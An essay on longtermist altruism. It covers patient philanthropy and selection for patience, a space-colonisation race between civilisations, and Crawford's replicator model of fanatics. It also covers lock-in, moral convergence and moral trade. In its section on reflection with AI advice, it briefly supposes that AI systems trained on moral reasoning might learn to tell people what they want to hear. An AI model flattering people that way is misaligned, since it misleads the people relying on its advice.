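According to Inside Philanthropy (2021), Trammell's paper "Patient Philanthropy in an Impatient World" argues that philanthropists can do more good by investing for future spending. A fund based on this idea started with $1 million from donors including Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, and hoped to raise $100 million. If $1 million grew one percentage point a year faster than the $20 trillion that billionaires now own, it would take about 1,700 years to catch up.

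Few institutions have lasted that long. One critic of perpetual charities points out that many temples and hospitals in the Greco-Roman world had endowments, and that none is known to survive. Conquest, expropriation, religious change and ordinary decay destroyed them. Defenders reply that a new fund could still have a reasonable chance of success, and that some of the old ones may not have been meant to last. But if patient funds lose even an extra 1% of their wealth each year to theft, taxes or mismanagement, a one-point advantage in saving disappears.

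The law gives patient altruists some help. The Conversation's *Dead billionaires whose foundations are thriving today can thank Henry VIII* describes the Rule Against Perpetuities, which restricts how long people can control property after they die, including fortunes they leave to their families, but exempts money given to charity. However, governments can also force charities to spend, and a fund that earns 5% a year and has to spend 5% doesn't grow. In 2021, two American senators proposed minimum payouts for donor-advised funds, accounts in which people set aside money to give later. These funds then held almost $150 billion.

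Trammell calculates that such a rule could be nearly as bad for a patient donor as losing all her money. If she provides a tiny part of a cause's funding and impatient donors provide the rest, they will spend heavily now and leave little for later. A dollar from her adds almost nothing today but could be very valuable once their money has run out, so forcing her to spend early wastes most of the good she could have done. As her share of the cause's funding approaches zero, the fraction of her budget that she would give up to avoid the rule approaches 100%.

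Even without such a rule, impatient donors have an advantage over a patient one. They know that she will pay for the cause later, so they can spend more of their own money at once. *Discounting for patient philanthropists* (Trammell 2020) treats this interaction as central to the donor's problem. Trammell has guessed elsewhere that a perfectly patient donor to a narrow cause, matched by one equally rich donor of ordinary impatience, should wait about fifty years before spending anything. A patient donor who wanted to raise human consumption in general might have to wait a thousand years. Trammell thought she would probably never reach that point, though waiting could still do the most good in expectation.

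Not all altruists are patient, either. Trammell cites a survey of people in the effective altruism movement, which tries to find the most effective ways to do good. Of the 377 who answered a question about time preference, 44% did not discount future well-being at all, but 10% discounted it by at least 5% a year. Those 10% would lose influence to a typical saver no matter how generous they were.

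A fund can also survive but stop serving its original purpose. *The Quick (Spending) and the Dead*, an essay in the Vanderbilt Law Review, combines data on foundation donors with a large archive of tax returns. It reports that when a foundation's last living donor dies, the foundation's administrative costs rise by about 12% relative to its grants, and the share of its assets that it spends each year falls by about 7%. The essay interprets this as managers departing from what the donors wanted. Selection for patience would favour the lower spending, so a foundation whose managers mainly wanted to keep their jobs could outgrow one that faithfully gave its money away. In that case, Christiano's mechanism would benefit the managers.

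In *Long Legacies And Fights In A Competitive Universe*, the economist Robin Hanson finds it puzzling that selection for patience hasn't already had more effect. He notes that nations, religions and firms have competed to shape the future for a long time. If the winners took a long view, they would have saved heavily to earn high returns. Yet returns have long stayed well above the rate of economic growth, which suggests that hardly anyone with much money has done so.

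Hanson considers three explanations. Genes may still control how people value the future. A child carries half of each parent's genes, so a parent who cared only about spreading their genes would discount by a factor of two per generation, or about 2.5% a year if generations last 28 years. Or humans may be so bad at long-term planning that groups have learned not to trust them with large savings. Hanson leans towards a third explanation, that cultures have found ways to pursue a few long-term aims but not yet a general method.

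The puzzle is awkward for Christiano because a group that discounted the future by 2.5 percentage points a year less than everyone else could go from 1% of the wealth to half in about 180 years. There has been enough time for that to happen many times. His best reply is that no group has been able to keep its values and property intact for long enough, and that better technology will change this. If so, the past neither directly supports his forecast nor refutes it.

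### Patience without altruism

Even if patient people outcompete impatient ones, how much influence altruists gain would depend on what else patient people want. Christiano expected narrow self-interest to die out, because people who care only about their own lives don't care about the world a thousand years from now. But a patient person might want her family to rule a galaxy, or her religion to fill it.

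In the simplest case, altruists own 1% of the wealth, equally patient people with other aims own 4%, and impatient people own the rest. Once the impatient have lost almost everything, altruists own a fifth of the total. They then produce most of the value if their efficiency ratio is above 4, whereas with 1% of the wealth they needed a ratio above 99. If the other patient people start with 19%, the altruists' share levels off at 5%, and they need a ratio above 19. Selection for patience could therefore make the 1% claim much easier to satisfy without bringing altruists close to a majority.

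Christiano tried to judge what people want for the distant future, apart from their near-term interests. He thought these preferences resembled people's stated moral views, that people would be willing to reflect on them, and that reflection would leave them reasonably well aligned. He admitted that this was an empirical question he was poorly equipped to answer, and that he was thinking mostly of academics and intellectuals.

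Hanson's evidence is less encouraging. Religious and ideological groups are the clearest case he finds of accepting short-term losses for long-term gains. They proselytise by teaching the young, preaching to possible converts and making it hard for members to leave. If these groups already take the longest view, ideological preferences may start with an advantage.

### Two civilisations racing for the stars

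People who want to do good with their resources might lose to people who want only to expand. Shulman examined this worry by imagining two neighbouring civilisations that start to settle an otherwise empty universe at about the same time. The Eudaimonians want to turn star systems into large numbers of people living rich, happy lives. The Locusts want only to spread as fast as possible, and produce much less well-being or even negative well-being. He argued that the Eudaimonians would compete almost exactly as well, because they could spread at nearly full speed and postpone creating happy lives until they had reached the most distant accessible galaxies.

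The Eudaimonians' probes would have to carry slightly more data than the Locusts'. A self-replicating probe would need an artificial intelligence, astronomical records for navigation and a vast store of technical knowledge. Shulman supposed that instructions to create good lives later might add one part in a billion to this data. The instructions could be shorter if they only told the probe to obey orders sent after it. The rest of the probe could weigh orders of magnitude more than its data storage, so the instructions might slow it by only a trillionth. By the time the Locusts had travelled 10 billion light-years, the Eudaimonians would be a hundredth of a light-year behind. Meteorite impacts and the uneven spacing of stars would make much more difference.

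Shulman's conclusion depends on there being a limit to how far colonisers can expand. There is one, because the expansion of the universe carries galaxies beyond some billions of light-years out of reach. In an infinite universe full of unclaimed stars, even a speed disadvantage of a trillionth would eventually be decisive. After a trillion trillion light-years, the Eudaimonians would be a trillion light-years behind and the Locusts would have surrounded them. The conclusion also requires the probes to keep their goals. Shulman thought this would be much easier for them than for animals, because computers can compare copies of their instructions and correct errors.

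Racing could also waste the resources the racers are competing for, which Hanson has called "burning the cosmic commons". A civilisation might take apart solar systems to build rockets that were only slightly faster. Shulman expected the Eudaimonians to join in at first, when the extra speed won them more resources than they burned. They would stop as unclaimed galaxies ran short, and they would have no reason to burn the last ones they reached.

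Hanson broadly agreed with Shulman's argument. He said that a civilisation that started with a large fraction of the frontier could end up with a large fraction of the unburned resources if it was patient enough to compete as hard as the others first, but that this would take a lot of foresight and self-control. Shulman replied that programming self-control into a probe is a different problem from finding a human who has it.

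Another commenter doubted that settlers could defend what they had claimed without spending everything on weapons. Shulman answered that the distances between stars are very large. He accepted that the need for defence might prevent some very patient plans, such as waiting trillions of years for the universe to cool so that each unit of energy could run more computation. But he said the settlers could still use their resources quickly, before anyone took them.

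If all of this is right, competition in space preserves the altruists' share without increasing it. Altruists who launched 1% of the probes would end up with about 1% of the galaxies. This is less than Christiano expected from saving, but it is enough for the 1% claim if the efficiency ratio is high.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith questioned even this in a 2025 talk, *Can goodness compete?* He examined the "strategy-stealing assumption", which holds that people with good values have no inherent disadvantage because they can copy whatever their rivals do. He imagined "locusts" that value burning resources for its own sake. They would destroy a galaxy to reach the next one 1% faster, but an altruist who copied them would destroy what she wanted to obtain. Two civilisations that both wanted to use the galaxies could agree to slow down, whereas locusts would gain nothing from such an agreement.

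Other differences in values could put altruists at a disadvantage. They may refuse to lie or steal, may have fragile humans to protect, and may spend more on preventing their values from drifting. They might also delay launching their probes while they think about what to do with the galaxies. Carlsmith suspects that the best futures would require people to restrict competition, for example by forbidding the creation of locust-like beings. But this also frightens him, because it could require enough control to lead to tyranny or stagnation.

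How much the locusts would gain depends heavily on whether a star system is easier to defend than to attack. One reader of the talk thought there was perhaps an 80% chance that defence has the advantage, and estimated that ignoring locusts would lose about 20% of the expected value. Carlsmith said he was no expert on the physics and was struck by how confident other people were.

### When a fanatical group spreads faster

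The most detailed reply to Christiano's forecast comes from Neil Crawford, who wrote it during a 2024 fellowship at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group concerned with preventing extreme suffering in the future. Crawford (2024), in *Should we expect the future to be good?*, models values as competing for followers. If *x* is a group's share of the population, *f* is the rate at which it spreads and *f̄* is the average rate for everyone, then its share changes according to the replicator equation

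d*x*/d*t* = *x*(*f* − *f̄*)

A group's share of the population grows if it spreads faster than average and shrinks if it spreads more slowly. With only two groups, the ratio of their sizes is multiplied by *e*^(*st*) over a time *t*, where *s* is the difference between their rates of spread. The saving model above is therefore a special case in which *s* is the difference between two discount rates and shares of wealth replace shares of the population.

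Crawford first grants Christiano's assumptions. The only groups are altruists who care about the long term and people who don't, and altruists start with 1% and spread at a rate of 1.1, compared with 1 for everyone else. Crawford states that altruists reach 5% in 7 units of time, but his equation gives ln(99/19) / 0.1, or about 16.5. After 7 units they would have only about 2%. The error doesn't affect his argument, since altruists still take over eventually, and his figures for faster growth are about right. If altruists spread at a rate of 1.5, they have about 11% after 5 units and 60% after 10.

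He then adds fanatics, who care intensely about the future but want one that Christiano would reject. His examples include Nazis, Maoists and religious fundamentalists. In his model, the fanatics begin with 0.2% of the population and spread at a rate of 1.8, the altruists begin with 1% and spread at 1.5, and everyone else spreads at 1.

| Time | Altruists | Fanatics | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
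| 0 | 1% | 0.2% | 98.8% |
| 5.4 | 12% | 12% | 77% |
| 8.4 | 20% | 50% | 30% |
| 15 | 5% | 94% | Under 1% |
| 20 | 1% | 99% | Nearly 0% |

The altruists' share grows at first, because most people belong to neither group and both groups are growing at the expense of everyone else. It peaks once the fanatics are numerous enough to raise the average rate to 1.5, then falls towards zero. The fanatics' small starting share delays this outcome but can't prevent it, just as a small starting fortune only delays a patient saver.

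Crawford accepts that no fanatical group is likely to keep such an advantage permanently. In a second example, altruists start with 5% of the population and ten fanatical groups have 9.5% each. The fanatical groups take turns spreading at a rate of 2, faster than the altruists' 1.5, while the other nine spread at 0.8. The altruists can still win, because each fanatical group averages only 0.92 over a full cycle. If each turn lasts one unit of time, altruists make up about 95% of the population after one cycle. The outcome therefore depends on each group's average rate over the long run, which nobody knows how to estimate.

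Altruists might do well because impartial concern for others appeals to many people, and most find fanatical ideologies hard to accept. Altruists may also be better at working out what is true and more willing to cooperate. But Crawford points out that fanatical movements have grown quickly in frightening times, when people wanted simple answers and a group to belong to. Fanatics are also more willing to seize power and silence opponents, so a few of them could have a lot of influence.

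Caution may hold altruists back. They care about the scale of what could go wrong, know that their actions could have unexpected effects, and suspect that their values might be mistaken. Someone who cares little about the distant future has fewer reasons to hesitate and can still affect it. Crawford gives the example of Donald Trump, whom he describes as probably focused on the short term, but whose decision to leave the Paris climate agreement could have had large long-term effects. This is a good objection to the idea that influence over the future always goes to those who want it most, but a weaker one to the claim about saving, since altruists who are too cautious to do anything drastic can still save money.

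The 1% claim is harder to refute than Christiano's forecast. Suppose the efficiency ratio is 1,000 and fanatics produce as little value per unit of resources as self-interested people do. In Crawford's main example, altruists then produce most of the value until about time 28, when their share falls below 0.1%. But the total value would be very small, and the fanatics might do harm.

### If lock-in comes first

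All of these processes take time. Lock-in, a state in which the values or institutions that govern the future can no longer change, could end them before they had much effect and leave influence with whoever held it at that moment.

Wei Dai, a frequent contributor to LessWrong, raised a version of this problem in the comments on Christiano's post. He said Christiano was assuming that humans would build systems that planned for the long term and kept their values before much more evolution took place. In Dai's view, Christiano also assumed that people would still have altruistic values to put into these systems, and that the systems would at least survive against competitors whose values drifted.

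Christiano agreed that he had not dealt with the transition. He had argued that values about the long term prevail in the long term, and suggested that these values are mostly altruistic at present. But they could change in important ways in the meantime, particularly while machine intelligence was being developed. He thought it more likely than not that people would handle this well, though he put the chance below 90%. His reasons were that everyone wants the same outcome, and that nobody could yet see an obstacle clearly enough to be confident it was too hard to overcome.

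Wei Dai doubted that everyone wanted the same outcome. Many researchers seemed happy to build AI systems out of a "heuristic soup", a mixture of rules of thumb with no stable goal, perhaps because they didn't care strongly about the distant future. He also worried that the stable systems humans could build in time might be too inefficient to survive competition, even if one of them could last as the sole power. Christiano replied that a competitor that couldn't reason about the future would be weak in the long run, and could win only through an irreversible victory, such as killing everyone else.

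This reply is a large concession, because an irreversible victory is one way for lock-in to happen early. A system that is worse than its rivals at planning for the next thousand years could still defeat them within the next ten. If that victory were permanent, its weakness at long-term planning would never matter.

Selection could do little in a short time. If patient altruists start with 1% of the wealth and theirs grows one percentage point a year faster than everyone else's, they have only 1.2% after 20 years and 1.6% after 50. If space settlement begins within years or decades, as Moorhouse and MacAskill think possible, and the first settlers divide the galaxies permanently, the division will roughly reflect the values and wealth people have now.

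Very fast growth might let altruists increase their share of wealth more quickly. In Forethought's *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*, MacAskill and Tom Davidson discuss whether philanthropists should save until AI systems begin to improve rapidly. They think returns of 10 to 100 times are plausible for investors who anticipate this, and that markets don't seem to expect it. If altruists multiplied their wealth by 100 while everyone else's stayed the same, they would go from 1% of the total to just over half. A tenfold gain would take them to about 9%. But other people own stock in AI companies too, and altruists' share of wealth grows only if their investments do better than everyone else's. MacAskill and Davidson also discuss the risk that donors' values will change as they wait. One remedy is for donors to irrevocably give their money to independent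 foundations whose constitutions commit the foundations to a particular purpose.

Altruists might prefer to lock in their own values early, before a rival overtakes them. Crawford suggests his model could help them decide when to do so. In his example with fanatics, the altruists' share peaks at time 8.4, but by then the fanatics have half the population and might impose their own values instead. Altruists who take moral uncertainty seriously would also hesitate to make any values permanent, including their own.

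The timing of lock-in largely determines whether Christiano was right to put avoiding disruption ahead of spreading altruism. If selection for patience has thousands of years to work, doubling the altruists' starting share from 1% to 2% would mean they own half of everything only about 70 years sooner, which is trivial in a future that could last billions. A war that ended civilisation would deprive them of that whole future. Christiano's priority makes sense on these assumptions, and Crawford's point that fanatics thrive in times of fear gives another reason to keep the peace.

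Now suppose that lock-in comes in 20 years. Altruists who start with 2% of resources have 2.4% by then, compared with 1.2% if they start with 1%, and the difference is permanent. If the efficiency ratio is 1,000, starting with 2% makes the future nearly twice as valuable. Avoiding catastrophe would still matter a great deal, but people who wanted altruists to have more influence could no longer rely on patience to achieve it.

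## Disagreement among altruists

In the model so far, all altruists agree. If they want different things, giving altruists more resources does less good by any one altruist's standard. Two people can both care about strangers for the strangers' own sake, and each can still fill a galaxy with something the other considers nearly worthless.

### How much disagreement the 1% claim can survive

Christiano guessed that a future based on everyone's long-term values would be worse than one based on his own by perhaps a factor of 10, and probably not 1,000. He wasn't guessing about altruists in particular, but his numbers are a useful illustration.

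Suppose altruists hold 1% of the resources and each of them, by her own standard, is 1,000 times as efficient as a self-interested person. If one altruist thinks the others' spending is worth a tenth as much as her own, then by her standard the group is only 100 times as efficient, and altruists produce about half of the value. They produce 9% with a hundredfold loss and 1%, the same as their share of the resources, with a thousandfold loss. The claim therefore holds for losses of up to about tenfold, the size Christiano thought most likely.

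He had personal reasons to expect a modest loss. He gave most weight to the parts of his values that depended least on accidents of history. He found values that came from being human more acceptable than values that came from his childhood, and those more acceptable than any that came from his current blood sugar. He also had strong intuitions about reciprocity, which made him more supportive of his peers' values. An altruist who felt none of this might see a much larger loss in the same future.

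The loss also depends on why the efficiency ratio is high. In the example of the idle star, the altruist used 100 times as much energy as the owner and got ten times as much well-being from each unit. Another altruist who used the whole star, but created minds no better off than the owner, would still be 100 times as efficient as the owner, so disagreement about which minds to create would reduce the value by a factor of 10. But the ratio might instead be high because only a few very particular experiences are worth much. Then an altruist who chose slightly different experiences might do hardly better than the owner. A higher ratio therefore doesn't necessarily make up for the loss from disagreement, because whatever makes self-interested people unlikely to choose the best use of resources could make altruists with slightly different values just as unlikely to choose it.

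### Agreement that may not last

MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that even under reasonably good conditions, most people with power probably won't both converge on an accurate view of what is good and be motivated to act on it. A surprising number of readers of their drafts expected that they would. On that view, even a global dictator would have a good chance of creating a mostly-great future, because he would work out what was best and then want to do it.

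People with very different worldviews already agree that health, wealth and autonomy are good. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that because these goods are useful for almost any purpose, people can agree on them without agreeing on anything deeper. For example, a society that values paperclips above all else and one that values staples above all else might both ban theft because it disrupts production, but they would still disagree about how to use a galaxy's resources.

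Technology could expose such differences. Someone who thinks well-being consists of pleasure and someone who thinks it consists of satisfied preferences can both support a hospital. But if each could design the best possible life, the first might choose undifferentiated bliss with few preferences, which the second might consider worse than an ordinary life. Moorhouse describes a similar split in the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*. Some people think a great future must have recognisably human values, while others think it must be radically different from humanity today, perhaps with other kinds of beings in charge. Both groups want to prevent an AI catastrophe, but they could disagree profoundly about what should come next.

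People value health and wealth mainly because they help them get other things, which is a good reason not to read much into agreement about them. This applies less to agreement that agony is bad, since people don't object to agony mainly because it stops them from getting other things. But people who agree that agony is bad can still have very different ideas about what kind of future to build.

Some present agreement may also come from pressure to conform. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of the Mormon Church, which endorsed polygamy until the American government pressured it intensely to stop. In 1890 the church's president announced a revelation against polygamy, and most Mormons now disapprove of the practice. If outside pressure can change sincere beliefs like this, agreement between societies that trade with and fear one another is weak evidence of what they would conclude independently.

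People have also done very little moral reflection so far, so their views may move much further apart. Two people who set off from the same spot in slightly different directions are still close together after 10 metres but far apart after 100 miles. MacAskill and Moorhouse model reflection as a random walk, in which the expected distance between two people's views grows with the square root of time. Reflecting for 100 times as long would make that distance ten times as large.

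The model assumes that nothing pulls people together, which is the point in dispute. Suppose instead that with every random step, each person also moves a tenth of the way back towards some common point. Along any one direction, a typical person then ends up about 2.3 steps from that point, however long she reflects. Without the pull, she would be about 100 steps away after 10,000 steps. Even a weak pull would keep people fairly close, so it matters a lot whether good arguments or shared human nature provide one.

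Past moral progress is weak evidence of such a pull. Over the last few centuries, many societies have abolished slavery, extended the vote and given women more rights. But people today got their values from the same history they are judging, so it isn't surprising that history seems to them to have moved in the right direction. MacAskill and Moorhouse quote Douglas Hofstadter's description of someone on a beach at sunset who feels lucky that the line of glints on the water points straight at her. They also cite a study by Jackson and Medvedev, which they say they haven't vetted. It found that views in Western countries and the rest of the world have grown further apart over the last 40 years on subjects such as divorce and euthanasia.

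By some standards there has also been regress. MacAskill and Moorhouse say that the United States would now have more than a billion people if American women had kept having at least four children each. On the total view, which is close to Christiano's, the fall in family size has arguably been an enormous loss, yet hardly anyone regrets it. Much of the progress people celebrate happened because mistreated groups protested and went on strike. People who never exist can't protest, and digital minds wouldn't if their makers had trained them to enjoy their servitude.

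### What two hedonists could disagree about

Suppose two altruists both become classical utilitarians after reflection, and so want as much pleasure and as little pain as possible. They still have to decide what pleasure is, which physical systems can feel it, what size of mind produces it most efficiently, and which experiences are best. MacAskill and Moorhouse call these the theory's "free parameters" and doubt that two people would settle all of them the same way without some fact about value to guide them.

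The philosopher Derek Parfit pointed out that the pleasures of quenching a thirst, listening to music and knowing that one's child is happy have no distinctive quality in common. One reply is that they all attract the person who has them, so hedonists could agree to create whatever experiences attract people most strongly. But many people value experiences that don't attract them, such as ones outside their comfort zone. Experimenters have even made mice strongly desire painful stimuli, and a hedonist could reasonably deny that these mice are enjoying themselves.

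These disagreements could lose a little of the value or all of it. If one hedonist thinks the other's favourite experience is a fifth as good as her own, the other's galaxy is worth a fifth as much to her. That loss is large enough for MacAskill and Moorhouse's argument, because a future that loses four-fifths of its possible value isn't mostly-great, but it doesn't refute Christiano's claim. If altruists had 1% of resources and their efficiency ratio fell from 1,000 to 200, they would still produce about two-thirds of the value.

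A disagreement about consciousness would be much worse. If one hedonist fills her galaxy with computers that the other believes feel nothing, the other sees no value there. Better science might resolve some of this by measuring how much energy each kind of mind uses, but it's less clear that any experiment could establish which minds feel pleasure, or how many seconds of one pleasure are worth a second of another.

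### With moral facts and without them

MacAskill and Moorhouse's most general argument is that convergence faces serious obstacles whether or not moral realism is true. Moral realism is the view that there are moral facts that hold regardless of what anyone thinks.

If there are such facts, people are more likely to end up with the same beliefs. But the truth would probably strike most of them as strange, even alien, and they might not want to act on it. Philosophers disagree about whether moral beliefs by their nature motivate people. If they don't, people could accept the truth and carry on as before, as many people do who think they should give more to charity. Even if moral beliefs do motivate people, they might avoid learning the truth, just as they avoid lectures about giving.

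This argument is good for people in general but weaker for altruists who want to do whatever is best, because they already want to act on the truth, and learning it should change what they do. Reluctance to learn or act on moral facts mostly lowers the altruistic share and does less to divide the altruists who remain. It could still divide altruists devoted to a particular cause, who might not want to hear that another cause matters more.

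If there are no moral facts, what is good for someone to pursue might depend on what she would want after ideal reflection. MacAskill and Moorhouse see little reason to expect different people to want the same things after such reflection. Each person would have to decide how to resolve conflicts among her beliefs, how much to trust intuition over a simple theory, and how far to depart from her initial views. Someone who doubts that there are objective moral facts will probably also doubt that there is a single correct way to reflect.

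This step is uncertain because people can agree without any moral facts if similar causes shaped them. Humans share an evolutionary history and have had to solve many of the same problems of living together, and reflection might remove their differences faster than it creates new ones. MacAskill and Moorhouse answer that shared human preferences are far too weak to pick out one kind of experience from an astronomical number. They are probably right that these preferences won't produce exact agreement, but they could still keep the loss from disagreement below tenfold, which would be enough for the 1% claim to hold if the efficiency ratio is 1,000.

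Some readers told MacAskill and Moorhouse that after reflection they would still want other people to get what those people wanted. If enough altruists felt this way, each would see some value in the others' projects even if they didn't share their tastes. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this hope to a six-year-old's confidence that she and a classmate will be best friends forever, because both people might be unrecognisable after so much reflection.

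### Reflection with better evidence and advice

The best case for convergence starts from the fact that many moral disputes are partly about non-moral facts. For example, two people may disagree about legalising euthanasia because they expect different consequences. Hassan, in *Moral Disagreement and Arational Convergence*, calls a moral disagreement fundamental if it would persist even if everyone involved were rational, open to new evidence and fully informed of the relevant non-moral facts. Nobody has ever met those conditions, so we don't know how much of today's disagreement is fundamental.

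Advanced AI could give people better conditions for reflecting on ethics. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect that AI systems will eventually reason about ethics better than any human. Each person could also run billions of simulations of herself reflecting for millions of years from different starting points. Bostrom has compared the most celebrated philosophers to dogs walking on their hind legs, barely able to do philosophy at all. If he is right, philosophers' failure to agree so far is weak evidence about whether better thinkers would agree.

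Ordinary experience also gives some support to convergence. People who reflect often reach conclusions that their earlier selves would have found persuasive, and people tend to trust someone more if she has thought about a question for longer. One defender of convergence thought it about 75% likely that a non-tiny fraction of all possible minds, ours included, would end up wanting roughly the same things, though he said the figure wasn't robust. A critic replied that people might share these habits of thought because they conform to one another. If so, societies that had never been in contact would show much less agreement.

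Convergence might not require most people to reflect. *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* (MacAskill and finm, 2025) summarises the case against convergence for an online forum, where Moorhouse posts as finm. One reader there suggested that a few people who actively look for the good could gradually influence everyone else over many generations. Moorhouse answered that this works only if better views are also more persuasive, and that bad ideas might spread more easily even among people who reason well. The reader thought that the search for truth would still move people somewhat towards true views unless those views were especially hard to spread. A complicated truth might lose to a simpler idea, but the simpler idea could closely approximate it.

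Whether an approximation is good enough depends on the goal. It would probably miss a mostly-great future if the target is as narrow as MacAskill and Moorhouse think. But a world of altruists who each achieved a fifth of what was possible would do very well by the standard of the 1% claim.

Good advice may be hard to get in practice. In the discussion thread, Moorhouse notes that training an AI system in a skill is much easier when there is plenty of uncontroversial data about the right answers. Moral reasoning has no such data, so systems might learn to tell people what they want to hear. People might also reject good advice. Someone buying her partner a birthday present may suspect that after years of impartial reflection she would spend the money on strangers, but still buy the present. MacAskill and Moorhouse think most people would treat the advice of their idealised selves similarly.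 An altruist has more reason to listen, but she might also refuse if advised to give up the cause she had devoted her life to.

### The estimate of 5 to 10%

In his 2022 book *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill put the expected value of the future, given survival, at less than 1% of what it could be. Arguments about convergence and compromise moved him closer to 10%, and further analysis lowered his estimate slightly, to between 5% and 10%. He and Moorhouse measure this against the best feasible future, which they place at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. The forum summary by MacAskill and finm describes the range as MacAskill's own best guess. The estimate leaves out the risk of astronomical suffering, which the summary calls "a big caveat".

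The range is a judgement, not the result of a calculation or survey. It is also an average, so it could mean that the future will almost certainly achieve about 7% of its potential, or that it has a 7% chance of achieving nearly all of its potential and will otherwise be worth very little. MacAskill's optimism comes mostly from the possibility that people with different values will trade with one another, and much less from the hope that they will agree.

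In the model, if the efficiency ratio were 1,000 and people with the right values held about 5 to 10% of the resources and didn't trade, the future would be worth 5 to 10% of the best possible one. The estimate is therefore compatible with Christiano's claim that altruists produce most of the value. But it doesn't support the claim, because a future in which everyone produced a mediocre amount of value could be worth just as much.

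The estimate affects what altruists should work on. Suppose humanity has an 80% chance of surviving and a surviving future is worth 10% of the best feasible one. MacAskill calculates that guaranteeing survival would add 2% of the best feasible value, while making every surviving future as good as possible would add 72%, or 36 times as much. If a surviving future were worth 50% of the best, the second gain would be only four times the first. MacAskill thinks it is probably harder to improve surviving futures than to make survival more likely, so he doesn't conclude that improving them should come first.

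### Whether altruists should seek power for themselves

If an altruist expects other altruists to use their resources in ways she considers nearly worthless, she might conclude that she should get as much power as possible for herself. MacAskill and Moorhouse take this inference seriously and distinguish three possibilities: almost nobody would converge, even in good conditions; humans would mostly converge with one another but not with aliens or AI systems; or a reasonably high fraction of humans, aliens and AI systems would all converge.

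They think convergence among humans alone is less plausible than many people do, because people would probably converge on the same precise values only if something in the world itself led them there, and it would then lead other beings there too. The defender of convergence mentioned above reached a similar view in a different way. He gave about a 40% chance to humans ending up with different values, 45% to wide convergence and only 15% to convergence based on peculiarities of human beings.

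MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that there is an argument for seeking power if nobody converges, but they think the stakes are low in that case. Suppose someone has a billionth of all power, and the future is on track to achieve a hundred-millionth of the value it would have if she had all the power. The second fraction is larger because she might influence major decisions or trade with others. If she spends her life gaining power and multiplies her share by 100, the future still achieves only about a millionth of that value.

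Now suppose that many beings would converge, that humanity has an 80% chance of surviving, and that a surviving future is worth 10% of the best feasible one. If she raises the chance of survival by one in 100,000, she also gains a millionth of the best feasible value. She would gain the same by raising the value of surviving futures by slightly more than that amount. MacAskill and Moorhouse think that someone who devoted her life to either goal could gain more than this, so she should act mainly as if convergence is likely.

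They offer no evidence for that last step, which is demanding. If each person could raise the chance of survival by one in 100,000, then 20,000 people could eliminate the entire 20% risk. An effect that large might be realistic for a talented person working on a neglected problem, but it can't be true of everyone who tries. The assumption that she could multiply her power by 100 is equally arbitrary. If she could multiply it by 10,000, she would gain about one part in 10,000, and she would have to raise the chance of survival by one in 1,000 to match it.

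The reply also depends on how likely each possibility is. If she thinks it is nine times as likely that nobody converges as that many do, her ordinary efforts are worth as much as seeking power only if they add nine parts in a million in the case where many converge. The reply also assumes that the best feasible future is equally valuable to her in both cases. MacAskill thinks he would care less about cosmic outcomes if nobody converged, which strengthens his reply, but he and Moorhouse call this consideration much more debatable.

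MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that the reply fails for people who are already extremely powerful. Someone who held 0.01% of all power and increased it 100-fold would control 1%, and could gain about 1% of the possible value even if she achieved value only in proportion to her power. She would have to raise humanity's chance of survival by 10 percentage points to add as much. The reply is therefore weakest for the people whose pursuit of power would matter most.

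Other considerations could restrain them. If nobody's values converge, a ruler's own values might also change beyond recognition as she reflected, so power for her future self could be worth little to her now. In the simple model, a person unsure whether her values are right also gains nothing on average from concentrating power. If 1% of people have the right values, choosing one person at random to rule gives a 1% chance of an excellent future, while sharing power equally gives the right values 1% of the resources. Concentrating power does worse than sharing it if people with the right values and a small share of power can achieve disproportionately more through trade, or if people who seek power tend to have worse values than average.

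The three possibilities also leave out the case Christiano expected, in which people's values overlap a good deal without becoming the same. Suppose an altruist thinks other altruists' spending is worth a tenth as much as her own. She can either double her own resources or persuade 100 self-interested people, each as rich as she is, to become altruists. If the efficiency ratio for her own spending is 1,000, persuading them adds about ten times as much value by her standard as doubling her resources. If she thought other altruists' spending was worth only a thousandth as much as her own, persuading them would add nothing, because their spending would be worth no more to her than before.

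## Trade and shared funding between people with different values

An altruist who can't persuade other people to share her values may still be able to trade with them. The calculations so far have mostly assumed that each group spends its own resources on its own aims. If the groups can trade, altruists who start with 1% of the resources could get far more of what they want than they would by using that 1% on their own.

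### Moral trade

People usually trade because they have different needs or tastes, but *Moral Trade* (Ord 2015) describes trades that people can make because they have different moral views. In its example, Victoria is a vegetarian who wants to reduce the suffering of farm animals. Her friend Paul gives 10% of his income to charities that help people in poor countries. He doesn't think animals matter morally, and he eats meat because it is convenient. They agree that Paul will give up meat as long as Victoria gives 1% of her income to fight poverty. Victoria roughly doubles her effect on animal suffering, and Paul raises several hundred dollars a year for the poor by putting up with a small inconvenience. Both think the deal makes the world better, though they still have different moral views.

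Even people on opposite sides of an issue can trade. Rebecca plans to give $1,000 to a campaign for gun rights, and Christopher plans to give $1,000 to one for gun control. Their gifts would largely cancel out, so both would rather send the $2,000 to Oxfam, a charity they both support. The deal can work even if each of them thinks their own side's campaigners are twice as effective as the other side's. Rebecca would then see the two campaign gifts as equivalent to a single $500 gift for gun rights, so she gains from the deal if she values a dollar for Oxfam more than 25 cents for gun rights.

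Ord thinks the main practical obstacle is trust. Victoria has to know that Paul isn't secretly eating meat, and also that he wouldn't have given it up anyway. Inspections and penalties can help keep Paul from eating meat, but no contract can establish what he would have eaten without the deal. Moral trade can also reward bad behavior, since someone who sees nothing wrong with meat might start eating it in the hope that a vegetarian will pay him to stop. Ord doubts that the gains could match those from ordinary trade, which made cities and modern technology possible, though he thinks they may still be large.

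### The galaxy deal

The gains could be much larger if people were dividing up the universe. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* describes a scenario in which most people hold ordinary moral views, by which a common-sense utopia achieves most of the possible value. A smaller group are total utilitarians, who want as much happiness as possible. The majority takes the Milky Way and the utilitarians take all the other galaxies within reach. The future is then close to perfect by both groups' standards, because the majority gets its utopia and the utilitarians give up only one galaxy out of about 20 billion.

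Suppose the utilitarians start with 1% of the resources, and each unit produces 1,000 times as much value in their hands as in the majority's. If a future in which the majority uses all the resources is worth 1 by the utilitarians' standard, the future is worth about 11 without trade and almost 1,000 with the deal. The deal gives the utilitarians nearly all of the resources, so they would produce nearly all of the value even if they used resources no more efficiently than the majority, and their original 1% matters only for bargaining.

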